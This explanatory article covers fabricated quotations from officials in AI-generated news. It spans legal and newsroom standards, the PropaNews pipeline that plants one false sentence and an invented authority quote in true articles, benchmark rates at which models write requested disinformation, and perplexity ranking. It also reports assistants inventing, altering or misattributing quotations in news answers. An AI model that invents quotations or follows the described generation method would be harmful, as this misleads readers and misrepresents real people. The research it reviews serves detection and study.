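# Fabricated quotations from real officials in machine-generated news: how they are made, how to check them, and what they do to public trust

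## What counts as a fabricated quotation

A fabricated quotation is a passage in quotation marks that a writer credits to a person or body that never said, wrote or approved the words. The cases with the widest consequences involve officials, which here means holders of public office, party leaders in a legislature, and public bodies that speak through a spokesperson. People invented quotations long before computers existed, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made inventing them quick and sometimes accidental. These models can write text in the form of a news report (machine-generated news), and news reports usually quote someone.

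### How a model produces words nobody said

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and writes by choosing from them. The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of one. The program computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text that a user supplies at the start, whether a question, an instruction or half a paragraph, is the prompt. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, write the arithmetic as a sum. With $P$ for the probability that the model assigns, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ for the tokens of a text, it comes to this:

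$$\log P(\text{text}) = \log P(w_1) + \log P(w_2 \mid w_1) + \cdots + \log P(w_n \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

In words, the score of a whole text is the sum of the scores of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The same probabilities can therefore generate new text or measure how expected an existing text is. (Averaged over tokens, that measurement gives perplexity, by which some researchers rank candidate quotations.)

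The calculation a language model uses to predict the next word doesn't refer to any event outside the text. Suppose, in an invented example, that a report says a storm has closed a harbour, names the fisheries minister, Orla Tennick, and opens a quotation mark. In the news reports used to train models, what comes next is nearly always the kind of sentence ministers say. The model is therefore likely to produce such a sentence, whether or not any minister spoke.

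A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact when nobody asked for a falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, the chatbots gave three different titles and dates, all of them wrong. A dissertation title is a good stand-in for a quotation because only one exact wording is correct, but many others sound plausible.

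The first part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, in which a model fits the statistics of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this process leads to errors even if every sentence in that text is true. They compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a given sentence is valid, and show that a model's rate of erroneous output is at least roughly twice its rate of misjudgement. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from this stage to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. What a minister said on a particular day is much more like a birthday than like spelling, at least until other outlets have reprinted it many times.

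The other part is how models are graded. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who tune for those tests end up rewarding guesses. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes this emphasis, arguing that hallucination comes from the nature of generative models and that better incentives cannot give them a link to the world. On either account, a fluent sentence in a minister's style is no evidence that the minister said it.

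### What quotation marks tell a reader

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court libel case over a magazine profile, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that quotation marks generally indicate a verbatim passage. They add authority to a statement and let readers judge the speaker directly instead of relying on the writer's description. Context can show that a quotation isn't verbatim, as when a reviewer prints an obviously hypothetical conversation, but ordinary journalism has no such signal.

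Kennedy described two ways an invented quotation can injure the speaker. It may attribute a false fact to the speaker, as in the opinion's example of an official who "admits" to a conviction for a serious crime when he was never convicted. Or it may suggest arrogance or an attitude that the speaker does not have, whether or not its content is true. Self-incriminating quotations are especially easy to believe because people seldom volunteer things that damage them.

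People also act on what they hear officials have said. On the morning of 7 April 2025, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause on tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide. Less than two hours later, accounts on X falsely reported him as saying that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC put the claim on screen and Reuters ran a story citing CNBC, but both then withdrew the claim. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025) reports that share values moved by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18.

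The figure makes the effect of the false attribution look more certain than it is. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, noted that prices began climbing at 10:09, two minutes before the first post on X, and that the original source of the headline remained unclear. Instead of quotation marks, the posts used Hassett's surname and a colon, which in a market headline attributes words to a person in much the same way. None of this required AI. On 9 April Trump did announce a 90-day delay for some tariffs, with China excepted, but the attribution to Hassett was still false, because a quotation is genuine only if the person said the words.

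Some officials can commit a state by speaking. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body that works on codifying international law, adopted principles under which a public declaration, spoken or written, may create legal obligations if it shows a will to be bound and uses clear and specific terms. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make such declarations by virtue of their office, while other officials can do so only in their own field and with the state's authorisation. The commission's examples include French statements in 1974 about ending atmospheric nuclear tests and the King of Jordan's 1988 waiver of claims to the West Bank. An invented declaration would bind nobody, because no authority made it. Since other states may rely on a real one, a foreign ministry that comes across a declaration has to establish quickly whether it is genuine.

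### Four ways to get a quotation wrong

In their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, classify the ways AI assistants mishandle quotations. The toolkit draws on more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. Staff at 22 media organisations evaluated the answers in June and July 2025. The assistants could cite web pages, so a missing source does not explain all the errors described below.

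The broadcasters use the term *fabricated quotes* only for quotations that the assistant invented outright, not for ones it garbled. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave one quotation from the Unite union and another from Birmingham City Council. Neither was in the pages that Perplexity cited for them, and one appeared under the heading "Key quotes". The broadcasters say only that the quotations "appear to be made up". This caution is right, because words missing from a cited page may exist somewhere else. Checking the cited pages can show that a citation is wrong, but a wider search is needed to show that a quotation was invented.

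An *altered quote* is based on something the person really said, but only some of the words match. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, as speaking of a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's evaluator found a likely source in news stories reporting that Trudeau had denounced a "stupid" trade war. If so, ChatGPT presented a journalist's paraphrase as a direct quotation.

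The third failure is naming the *wrong speaker*. When the words are real, the result is a misattributed quotation. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called her country's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the remark to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited named the right person. The broadcasters also count misleading descriptions of speakers as this kind of failure. For example, Perplexity quoted a man's comments on Zelensky's clothes and called him a "commentator", without mentioning that he was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

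The last type is a quotation that is not marked as one. In another answer about Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity mixed a source's exact words with paraphrase and left out the quotation marks. NPR's evaluator called this misleading and said it could count as plagiarism. Even if every word is genuine, the reader cannot tell whose words they are.

### Who has to have written it?

The broadcasters compare an answer with its source. That works for a speech, but much of what officials are quoted as saying is first drafted by someone else. An aide writes two sentences for a press release, and the minister reads them, perhaps changes a word, and approves them. A newspaper that prints them in quotation marks is quoting the minister, even if she never spoke them aloud. News agencies accept such quotations. John Daniszewski of the Associated Press (AP) cites a rule that lets its reporters use quotations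 from press releases if they check the material and write their own stories. The reporter has to choose the verb carefully, because "said in a statement" is accurate where "told reporters" would describe a conversation that never happened.

A statement that an official issues is the official's own, whether an aide or a chatbot drafted it. Drafting with chatbots is already ordinary practice in some places. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes thousands of pages of chatbot logs that two broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, obtained from cities in Washington state. Officials there had asked ChatGPT for mayoral letters, speeches, talking points and press releases. Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* describes a letter in which Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham, urged a state department to fund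 a crime victims coordinator for the Lummi Nation. Lund sent the letter, so a reporter who quotes from it quotes Lund, however much of it a machine drafted. Residents may feel that a mayor ought to disclose such help, but failing to disclose it does not make the quotation a fabrication.

Approval is harder to define. The mayors of Everett and Bellingham told Cascade PBS that staff members review all AI-generated content for bias and accuracy. That review counts as the mayor's approval if she has authorized those staff to speak for her, as she would a spokesperson. If a city lets a chatbot answer residents in the mayor's name and nobody reads the replies, the mayor has approved the tool but not any particular sentence. Quotations from those replies would count as fabricated despite the official letterhead, though a city attorney might argue otherwise.

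A quotation is fabricated if the named person neither said nor approved the words, regardless of who or what composed them. Proof that a chatbot wrote a statement is therefore not enough to show that it is fabricated, because the named person may have approved the draft. People can also write fabricated quotations themselves.

### Translation, tidying and the legal line

Translated quotations are a difficult case for the definition because they may contain none of the speaker's own words. They are acceptable because readers understand that the speaker used another language and that the translator is responsible for the meaning. Reuters' *Standards & Values* asks for idiomatic translation in a tone equivalent to the original. It also warns against translating a quotation back into its original language. If a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper and a reporter translates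 the printed English back into French, the result will almost certainly be wrong. Putting that result in quotation marks makes it an altered quotation, and French readers would have no reason to suspect it.

Newsrooms differ on whether reporters may correct the grammar in a quotation. According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *Cleaning quotes*, the AP Stylebook forbids any alteration, even to correct a minor error, and a reporter in doubt should drop the quotation or ask the speaker to clarify. Reuters accepts that correcting a grammatical error may be valid but does not allow rewording a phrase, and it usually recommends paraphrasing in awkward cases.

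American libel law allows more alteration, as the U.S. Supreme Court established in *Masson*. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for *The New Yorker* and attributed long passages to him in quotation marks. He sued over six passages that did not match more than 40 hours of taped interviews. As a public figure, he had to show that the defendants published a defamatory falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words does not meet that standard unless it causes "a material change in the meaning". It then compared the passages with the tapes.

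| Malcolm's published version | Masson on tape | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Senior analysts saw him as an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Material |
| Freud's house would be a place of "sex, women, fun" | Its library was "priceless"; elsewhere, talk of great parties there | Closer, but a jury could find it material |
| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked" the name | Immaterial |
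| Of a rude remark in a lecture: "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because "it was true" | Material |
| Analysts would call him the greatest "who ever lived" after Freud | Nothing with that substance or tone | Material |
| He refused to do "the honorable thing" and keep silent | He refused an offer that also included saving face and perhaps getting his job back | Material |

The Court was deciding only whether Masson could go to trial, so it had to assume that his denials were true. Malcolm maintained that she had not recorded some of the conversations but had typed up her notes of them. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in the second of two later trials found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but not reckless enough for libel.

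Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, objected to the test itself. White argued that a reporter who puts words in quotation marks knowing that the speaker did not use them has told a knowing falsehood, and that a jury can decide whether it was libellous. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." White's account better describes what quotation marks mean. The majority worried that reporters, who reconstruct speech from notes all the time, would lose their protection, but White replied that they could leave off the quotation marks.

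*Masson* sets only a minimum standard for judging whether a quotation is real. "It sounded better" was an altered quotation even though the alteration was legally harmless. Public figures must also prove more than negligence, so a newspaper that carelessly prints a quotation invented by a chatbot may owe the official no damages, even though the quotation is fabricated.

The appeals court had been willing to protect an altered quotation if it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Kennedy, writing for the majority, rejected this because readers would have no way to tell the subject's statements from the author's interpretation. The PBS standards memo *Handle Quotations with Care* takes a similar approach to editing. A producer may condense a speaker's words, but may not assemble a sentence the speaker never said, even one that sounds like something he might have said. Language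 models have made it an everyday hazard for a summary to appear as a quotation, because summarising is one of their most common uses. The Columbia Journalism Review reprints a *New York Times* admission that a remark it attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, was an AI summary of his views that the tool had "rendered as a quotation". The summary may have been fair to him, and might have needed no correction if it had been presented as a paraphrase.

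## How a language model is made to invent an official's statement

The tool that turned a summary of Pierre Poilievre's views into a quotation did so by accident. Researchers have also built systems that invent statements on purpose, and these are easier to study because the researchers published the steps. The fullest account is in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (Huang and McKeown, 2022), which introduces PropaNews, a dataset of partly false news articles. Its method is more elaborate than anyone would need today, but it shows each part of the process separately.

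Huang and McKeown wanted to train software to detect disinformation written by people, which requires many examples. Real examples are slow to collect because untrustworthy sites also print true stories, so someone has to check every claim, and because false articles often disappear soon after they are published. A program could generate the examples instead, as long as they resembled what human propagandists write.

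Earlier generators, of which Grover was the best known, produced rather different text. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) designed Grover to write a whole article from a headline. People found its articles more trustworthy than disinformation written by humans, but the articles could be odd. In one about Libyan oilfields that Huang and McKeown reproduce, a deputy oil minister supplies most of the facts, and at one point the quotation marks enclose "he said at a political conference" instead of anything he said.

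Grover's articles were also false nearly throughout. Huang and McKeown analysed about 40 human-written articles that spread false claims and found that more than 55% were accurate except for one or two claims. About a third used propaganda techniques. The researchers therefore decided to take a true article, falsify one important sentence and, in some cases, add propaganda to support it.

### One false sentence in a true article

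The researchers started with 4,535 news reports on major events, from outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. A summarising program scored each sentence in an article by how likely it was to belong in a summary. The researchers removed the sentence with the highest score because they expected that changing it would change the story most.

A language model called BART wrote the replacement. BART reads the text on both sides of a gap, then fills the gap from left to right, one token at a time. It had learned to do this by restoring sentences the researchers had removed at random, so its text usually suited the surrounding story.

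A sentence can suit the story without being false, however. Suppose the original says that police arrested 40 people at a harbour. BART might replace it with a sentence saying that police made arrests, which the original already implies. To prevent this, Huang and McKeown used an inference model, a program that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. They used it first as a source of rewards in training. With $y^*$ for the removed sentence and $y'$ for BART's replacement, the reward was

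$$r(y') = -P_{\text{nli}}(y^*, y')$$

where $P_{\text{nli}}$ is the estimated probability that the original implies the replacement. The reward is never above zero, and it comes closest to zero when the original lends the replacement no support.

BART wrote two versions for each gap. It produced $y'$ by sampling from its probabilities and a baseline, $y''$, by always taking the likeliest token. Training then minimised

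$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\bigl(r(y') - r(y'')\bigr)\sum_{t}\log P(y'_t \mid y'_0, \ldots, y'_{t-1}, h)$$

where $h$ stands for the article with its gap. The sum is the log probability of the sampled version, built up token by token. If that version earned a better reward than the baseline, training made it more likely, and if it earned a worse one, less likely. The researchers gave this term a hundredth of the weight of the ordinary training for fluency. It was still enough to cut the share of replacements that the original implied from 7.8% to 3.2%, and the inference model then filtered those out.

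A sentence that passes the filter may still be true, since the reporter may never have mentioned the matter in the original. The inference model cannot distinguish such sentences from false ones, so people had to check the results.

### A name and an opening quotation mark

For some of the articles, the language model then invented a quotation as an appeal to authority, a persuasion technique that supports a claim by citing an expert or official.

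Huang and McKeown first listed possible speakers. They took experts in fields such as economics and immunology from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people and things. They left out anyone born before 1940 and kept the 100 people in each occupation with the most recorded facts. They also used a program that recognises names to add the people mentioned in the article itself. Most of the officials probably came from the article, since news reports tend to name ministers and presidents.

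The researchers then placed a new gap directly after the false sentence. They began the text in that gap with a speaker's name, a verb such as "said" and an opening quotation mark, and BART wrote the rest.

That opening leaves a model very little choice. Take Orla Tennick, the invented fisheries minister whose harbour a storm has closed. If the text stops after her name, a model can continue in many ways. She might decline to comment, or be abroad, or have said nothing since Tuesday. Once the text reaches the quotation mark, all of these become very unlikely, because the sentence has already committed itself to her having spoken. A model that writes from left to right cannot go back and delete its opening. It can only choose tokens according to

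$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n \mid \text{article},\ \text{speaker's name},\ \text{verb},\ \text{opening mark})$$

and it treats everything to the right of the bar as given. The false sentence stands there too, so the statement that follows is likely to agree with it.

The researchers used BART to generate a candidate statement for each possible speaker and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. They also varied the wording around the quotations so that detectors could not rely on a single phrase.

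An invented statement can be dull and still work as an appeal to authority. One example alters an April 2011 Reuters report about a NATO air strike near the Libyan port of Brega. In the altered version, "officers from UN" conclude that a NATO strike hit a number of vehicles, while NATO is still investigating. The line tells readers almost nothing new, but it makes the account look confirmed.

### How the researchers decided what was false

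About 400 crowdworkers checked the generated sentences against reports from trustworthy news media, and only sentences they judged inaccurate went into PropaNews. A statement in quotation marks counted as accurate only if the person had made exactly the same statement, so workers had to mark paraphrases as inaccurate.

This is close to Justice White's view in *Masson* that words in quotation marks should be the speaker's own. It also means that "inaccurate" covers both fabricated and altered quotations. Workers who found no supporting evidence also had to choose "inaccurate", so the label may include some ordinary sentences that were true but hard to trace. This error is less likely for quotations, because BART would have had to produce a speaker's exact words by chance.

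The finished dataset has 2,256 articles, half of them real and half fake. About 340 of the fakes (30%) contain an appeal to authority. Another 30% use loaded language (emotive adjectives and adverbs), and the remaining 40% contain only the false information.

### Did the invented authorities make a difference?

Huang and McKeown asked crowdworkers to rate how believable they found 100 articles from PropaNews and 100 that the researchers had generated with the older Grover method. Three workers rated each article on a scale from 1 to 3. They found the PropaNews articles, which are mostly true, slightly more believable, with an average rating of 2.25 compared with 2.15 for Grover.

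The workers also saw the propaganda sentence and said how much it had affected their rating. For articles rated highly plausible, 29.2% said it had strongly affected their rating. This is weak evidence about invented quotations because the figure combines them with loaded language and depends on people knowing what persuaded them.

The detectors provide a more direct test. Huang and McKeown trained them on the full dataset and on versions without one or both propaganda techniques, then tested them on real and fake human-written articles from two fact-checking sites, PolitiFact and Snopes. The scores are AUC percentages. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real article, so 50 is no better than chance. The figures in brackets are standard deviations over four runs.

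| Detector and test articles | Full PropaNews | Without authority quotations | Without either technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, PolitiFact | 65.34 (±4.5) | 63.21 (±3.2) | 61.83 (±4.9) |
| Grover, PolitiFact | 60.43 (±6.2) | 58.28 (±4.2) | 52.82 (±3.3) |
| RoBERTa, Snopes | 53.03 (±3.7) | 50.78 (±1.8) | 52.77 (±2.7) |
| Grover, Snopes | 54.09 (±2.8) | 53.22 (±3.7) | 50.93 (±2.7) |

The invented quotations from authorities may have helped the detectors a little, but these results can't establish it. RoBERTa, a language model adapted here to classify articles, scored 65.34 on the PolitiFact articles after training on the full dataset and 63.21 after training without the quotations. That gap of about two points is smaller than the spread between runs of the same set-up. All four comparisons favour keeping the quotations, which is some evidence that they help. But RoBERTa's score on Snopes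 fell less when both techniques were removed than when only the quotations were, which looks like noise. The significance tests don't resolve this, because they compare PropaNews with earlier generators and not with its own reduced versions.

The paper's abstract also appears to mislabel the main result. It reports an improvement of 3.62 to 7.69% in F1, which balances how many fakes a detector catches against how many of the articles it flags are fake. But the results table contains only AUC, a different measure, and the smallest and largest AUC gaps between PropaNews and the best earlier generator are exactly 3.62 and 7.69.

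RoBERTa correctly flagged an article from the PolitiFact set after training on PropaNews articles, but not after training on Grover's. The excerpt reads like an ordinary press release from the commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration. Huang and McKeown comment that appeals to authority are common in human-written fake news, but by their count more than 73% of news articles also cite authorities. A detector that treated official statements as a sign of fake news would catch some fakes but also flag many honest reports. Huang and McKeown reply that detectors trained without any propaganda still work, so they must have learned more than how to recognise it. RoBERTa's PolitiFact scores support this better than its Snopes scores, which are close to chance.

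### Whether to release the generator

Huang and McKeown published the generated articles and the code for the detectors but did not release the generator because they feared that people would use it to produce political fake news, false medical information or fabricated evidence for legal proceedings.

Zellers and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about Grover three years earlier. They planned to release it because it was the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best alternative. Their argument depends on knowing which generator a forger will use. Withholding a generator helps only until forgers have another that is as good, and they soon did.

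### What changed with instruction-following models

A model that follows instructions, such as the ones behind today's chatbots, needs no special training to write in an official's voice. It has already learned how politicians talk from a vast range of text, and users can describe the text they want in ordinary language. They don't need the summariser, the inference model or the list of speakers.

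*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) illustrates how little effort it takes to invent an official's statement, because the study wasn't about disinformation. The researchers gave language models the profiles of real politicians to see whether the models could predict their votes. Some of the models' explanations drew on details of the politician's life and sounded plausible, but argued for a position the politician had not taken in the vote. In quotation marks, those explanations would have been fabricated quotations. The researchers warn that such text could spread false accounts of why politicians vote as they do.

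Research on deliberate fabrication has shifted from how to build a generator to how people use existing ones. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,798 fake articles using commercial models from OpenAI and Google, and a small open model for revisions. They took their categories from an earlier study of people who had an incentive to write fake news with AI help. Some articles are invented outright or built around a false claim, some imitate an existing report, and others distort true facts by changing a detail or putting a true claim in a false context.

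The models then revised each article in one of four ways. One, which Wang and colleagues call authority referencing, adds invented citations, quotations or attributions to recognisable people or institutions. The models revised about a quarter of the articles, roughly 1,700, this way. The method serves the same purpose as the appeal to authority in PropaNews, though detectors caught these articles more easily than some of the others, perhaps because an invented citation can be checked.

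### How often models refuse

Wang and colleagues report that models often refused to write fake news when given a single, plain request. Reviewers who checked a sample of 480 outputs the team went on to collect still found 7 refusals, 7 articles labelled as fiction in their own text and 17 that corrected the false statement they were supposed to promote.

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven models refused to write misleading news. (Hanxun Huang, the first author, is not the Huang of PropaNews.) The researchers took 60 topics from recent news, in fields such as health, politics and finance, and asked each model to fabricate a misleading article on each topic and to rewrite a true one so that it misled. When asked directly, the models on average failed to refuse 31.9% of the fabrication requests and 15.0% of the rewriting requests.

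Those averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every direct request of both kinds, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to refuse 78.3% of the fabrication requests. Kimi-K2.5 refused every fabrication request but failed to refuse 28.3% of the rewrite requests, so a model's refusal rate on one task doesn't reliably predict its rate on the other.

A model that does not refuse a request for misinformation may still respond with mostly true information. GPT-5.4 did not refuse 63.3% of the fabrication requests, but a fact-checking program with web access found support for 92.5% of the claims in the articles it wrote. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the program found support for only 17.0% of the claims. Comparing only how often the two models refuse would make them seem much more alike than they are.

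Newer models do not necessarily refuse more. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), researchers asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 fabricated claims. Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly refused 13 of them (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 refused 3 (0.6%). The other eight, including GPT-5.5, refused none. The results probably differ from those of *VEX-Bench* more because of the requests than because of the models' age. *VEX-Bench* asked for misleading articles on politically sensitive and medical subjects, whereas the posts promoted things that do not exist, which may look harmless. Neither study specifically requested a false quotation from a named official, so their figures only suggest how models would respond to such a request.

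The *VEX-Bench* topics named no person, institution or country, but the models added names. Most of the institutions were real, from 52% for GPT-5.4 to about 90% for Grok-4.1-Fast. Only 5% to 36% of the people were real, depending on the model, and they tended to be prominent figures such as Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. A typical fabricated article therefore pairs a real agency with a spokesperson who does not exist, so readers cannot verify a statement by checking that the agency exists.

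The cost has also changed. When asked directly, the models wrote an article for less than one US cent on average, and having an automated agent check it cost about 17 cents.

### When nobody asked for a quotation

Many fabricated quotations come from people who only wanted a summary or an answer about the news. The model produces these quotations in much the same way as in PropaNews, except that the researchers wrote the opening quotation mark there, while in a summary the model writes it. News writing is full of quotations, so a quotation mark is often a likely next token. The model then has to supply speech. If it has the source, the exact words are one likely continuation, but a smoother version may be almost as likely, and a closing quotation mark will fit either.

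A small example shows how this might happen. Perplexity's answer about Birmingham's refuse strike, which contained two apparently invented quotations, also altered a third. Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union, had spoken of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity changed these phrases to "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation", which are both reasonable paraphrases.

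The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the main report from the evaluation behind the broadcasters' toolkit. Of the answers to a shared set of questions, 1,053 contained direct quotations, and the EBU and BBC report significant problems with the quotations in 12% of these. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which had the lowest rate and quoted least often. These problems include altered and misattributed quotations as well as invented ones, so the 12% figure does not measure fabrication alone.

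Refusals offer almost no protection here because the requests are innocent. When a user asks whether Türkiye is in the EU, a safeguard that screens for harmful intent has nothing to detect. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of the evaluation's 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%.

That question produced one of the more serious alterations. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's version of the quotation ended by saying that they "remain unmet", and its answer did not name the speaker. The new wording turned a statement of principle into a judgment that Türkiye had not met the criteria.

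Summaries can also lose attributions that the source supplied. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok's legal and political disputes in the United States. They found at least one hallucination in 30% of the outputs. The rate was about 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. The models seldom invented names or numbers. More often they described a source in ways that the documents did not support, or turned an attributed opinion into a general statement. A reader may then mistake a lawyer's argument for an established fact.

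The main difference between deliberate and accidental inventions is that a forger chooses a statement because it supports a false claim, while an accidental quotation usually starts from something the speaker really said or thinks. The accidental kind is harder to spot because it agrees with what an informed reader already believes about the speaker. It also need not be blander than the original. According to the *New York Times* note about Poilievre, which Willison (2026) reproduces, in the speech the corrected article now quotes, he did not call politicians who changed allegiances "turncoats".

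## Why candidate quotes are ranked by perplexity

A forger who generates many statements has to choose one. In PropaNews, Huang and McKeown used a program to choose the statement with the lowest perplexity from the candidates for each article, which could number in the hundreds.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular language model. For a text of $T$ tokens, the definition is

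$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave each token in light of everything before it, then reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that at a perplexity of $k$, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among $k$ equally likely options. The lowest possible score is 1, for a text in which the model was certain of every token. The same sentence can score differently under another model or after a different opening paragraph.

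Write $s_i$ for the statement that BART wrote for speaker $i$. The PropaNews rule is then

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s_i}\ \text{Perplexity}(s_i)$$

BART generates only one statement for each speaker, so choosing a statement also chooses the speaker. The procedure has no separate step for judging who would have been likely to comment. A minister could be passed over for someone less suitable because BART happened to generate a clumsy sentence for her.

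### A worked example

In the earlier example of an invented storm that closed a harbour, the candidates are three invented officials. Orla Tennick is the fisheries minister, Aldo Wrenfield runs the port authority and Tamsin Rook is the governor. To keep the sums short, each word counts as one token and punctuation doesn't count.

| Candidate | Invented statement | Token probabilities | Probability of the whole | Perplexity |
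|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Tennick | "The harbour is closed" | 0.5, 0.4, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.025 | 2.51 |
| B: Wrenfield | "The breakwater had cracked" | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.001 | 5.62 |
| C: Rook | "We are doing everything we can to help" | 0.4 for each of eight | 0.00066 | 2.50 |

Rook's quote ranks first by a narrow margin, although it is the least probable statement as a whole. The model would produce her exact sentence about once in 1,500 tries, and Tennick's about once in 40. Wrenfield's quote, the only one that contains any news, ranks last by a wide margin.

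Averaging over length causes this. Each added token multiplies the total probability by at most one, so a ranking by total probability would favour very short statements. Dividing by $T$ removes that advantage, but it also lets predictable words offset unpredictable ones. Suppose Tennick's statement had continued with "until further notice", and the three extra words had probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. Her sentence would be less probable, but its perplexity would fall to 1.97, and the article would quote the minister instead of the governor.

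### What the rule has going for it

Huang and McKeown state the rule without arguing for it, but it is convenient. A language model computes token probabilities whenever it writes, so scoring takes little extra computation, and nobody has to read hundreds of quotations. The rule also removes the worst candidates. Garbled text scores badly, as *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out, because its tokens are hard to predict. A quotation from a speaker unconnected with the story, such as an immunologist in an article about a harbour, will often score badly too, because the article gives the model little basis for predicting it.

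Better evidence for the rule comes from other tasks. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) had language models write 16 answers to each problem and compared ways of choosing one. With a model from the Qwen family, the answer with the lowest perplexity was right for 78% of mathematics problems, compared with 71% for an average answer. With a Llama model, the figures were 48% and 39%. These gains are substantial for a method that takes so little compute. The gains were small for summaries of news articles, which are closer to quotations. Mathematics problems also have correct answers, which a decent model tends to reach by several routes, but no quote from Tennick can be correct if she said nothing.

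### What a low score leaves out

A low perplexity score means that the model gave the text a high probability, but the text can still be false. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* gives the example of "A dog is sleeping on the sofa", which can score well even as a rendering of a sentence about the weather. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that lower perplexity did not predict higher factual accuracy in generated texts on science topics. High certainty is a weak safeguard even when a model has the right answer available. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of hallucinations in such cases came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure.

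Averaging can also hide a single wrong word. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a wide class of language models, using a task in which the model copies a string of zeros and ones. If a model confidently copies some string correctly at every length, then at long enough lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. In their experiments, the two strings differed only in the last digit. Much the same can happen with an altered quotation. Suppose an added "not" reverses the meaning of a minister's statement, which is now 40 tokens long. If the model gives "not" a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 39 tokens a probability of 0.9, the statement's perplexity is 1.24, compared with 1.11 if all 40 tokens had a probability of 0.9.

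Perplexity scores are erratic for short texts such as quotations. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to score 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. The passages were all well written, so their scores should have been similar. But passages shorter than 25 tokens mostly scored anywhere from 100 to 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage made the text worse, yet the average score fell from 412 to 36, and the score rose for only 2.4% of passages. Few quotations in news reports reach 100 tokens, so ranking them by perplexity partly reflects their length and punctuation.

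The PropaNews paper also doesn't say which model did the scoring, or whether the score covered the speaker's name. The name could easily decide the result. Suppose the storm article has already mentioned Tennick but not Rook, so the two tokens of Tennick's name have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and those of Rook's name have 0.01 and 0.1. With the names included, Tennick's original four-word statement scores 2.15 and Rook's scores 4.15, so Tennick's ranks well ahead.

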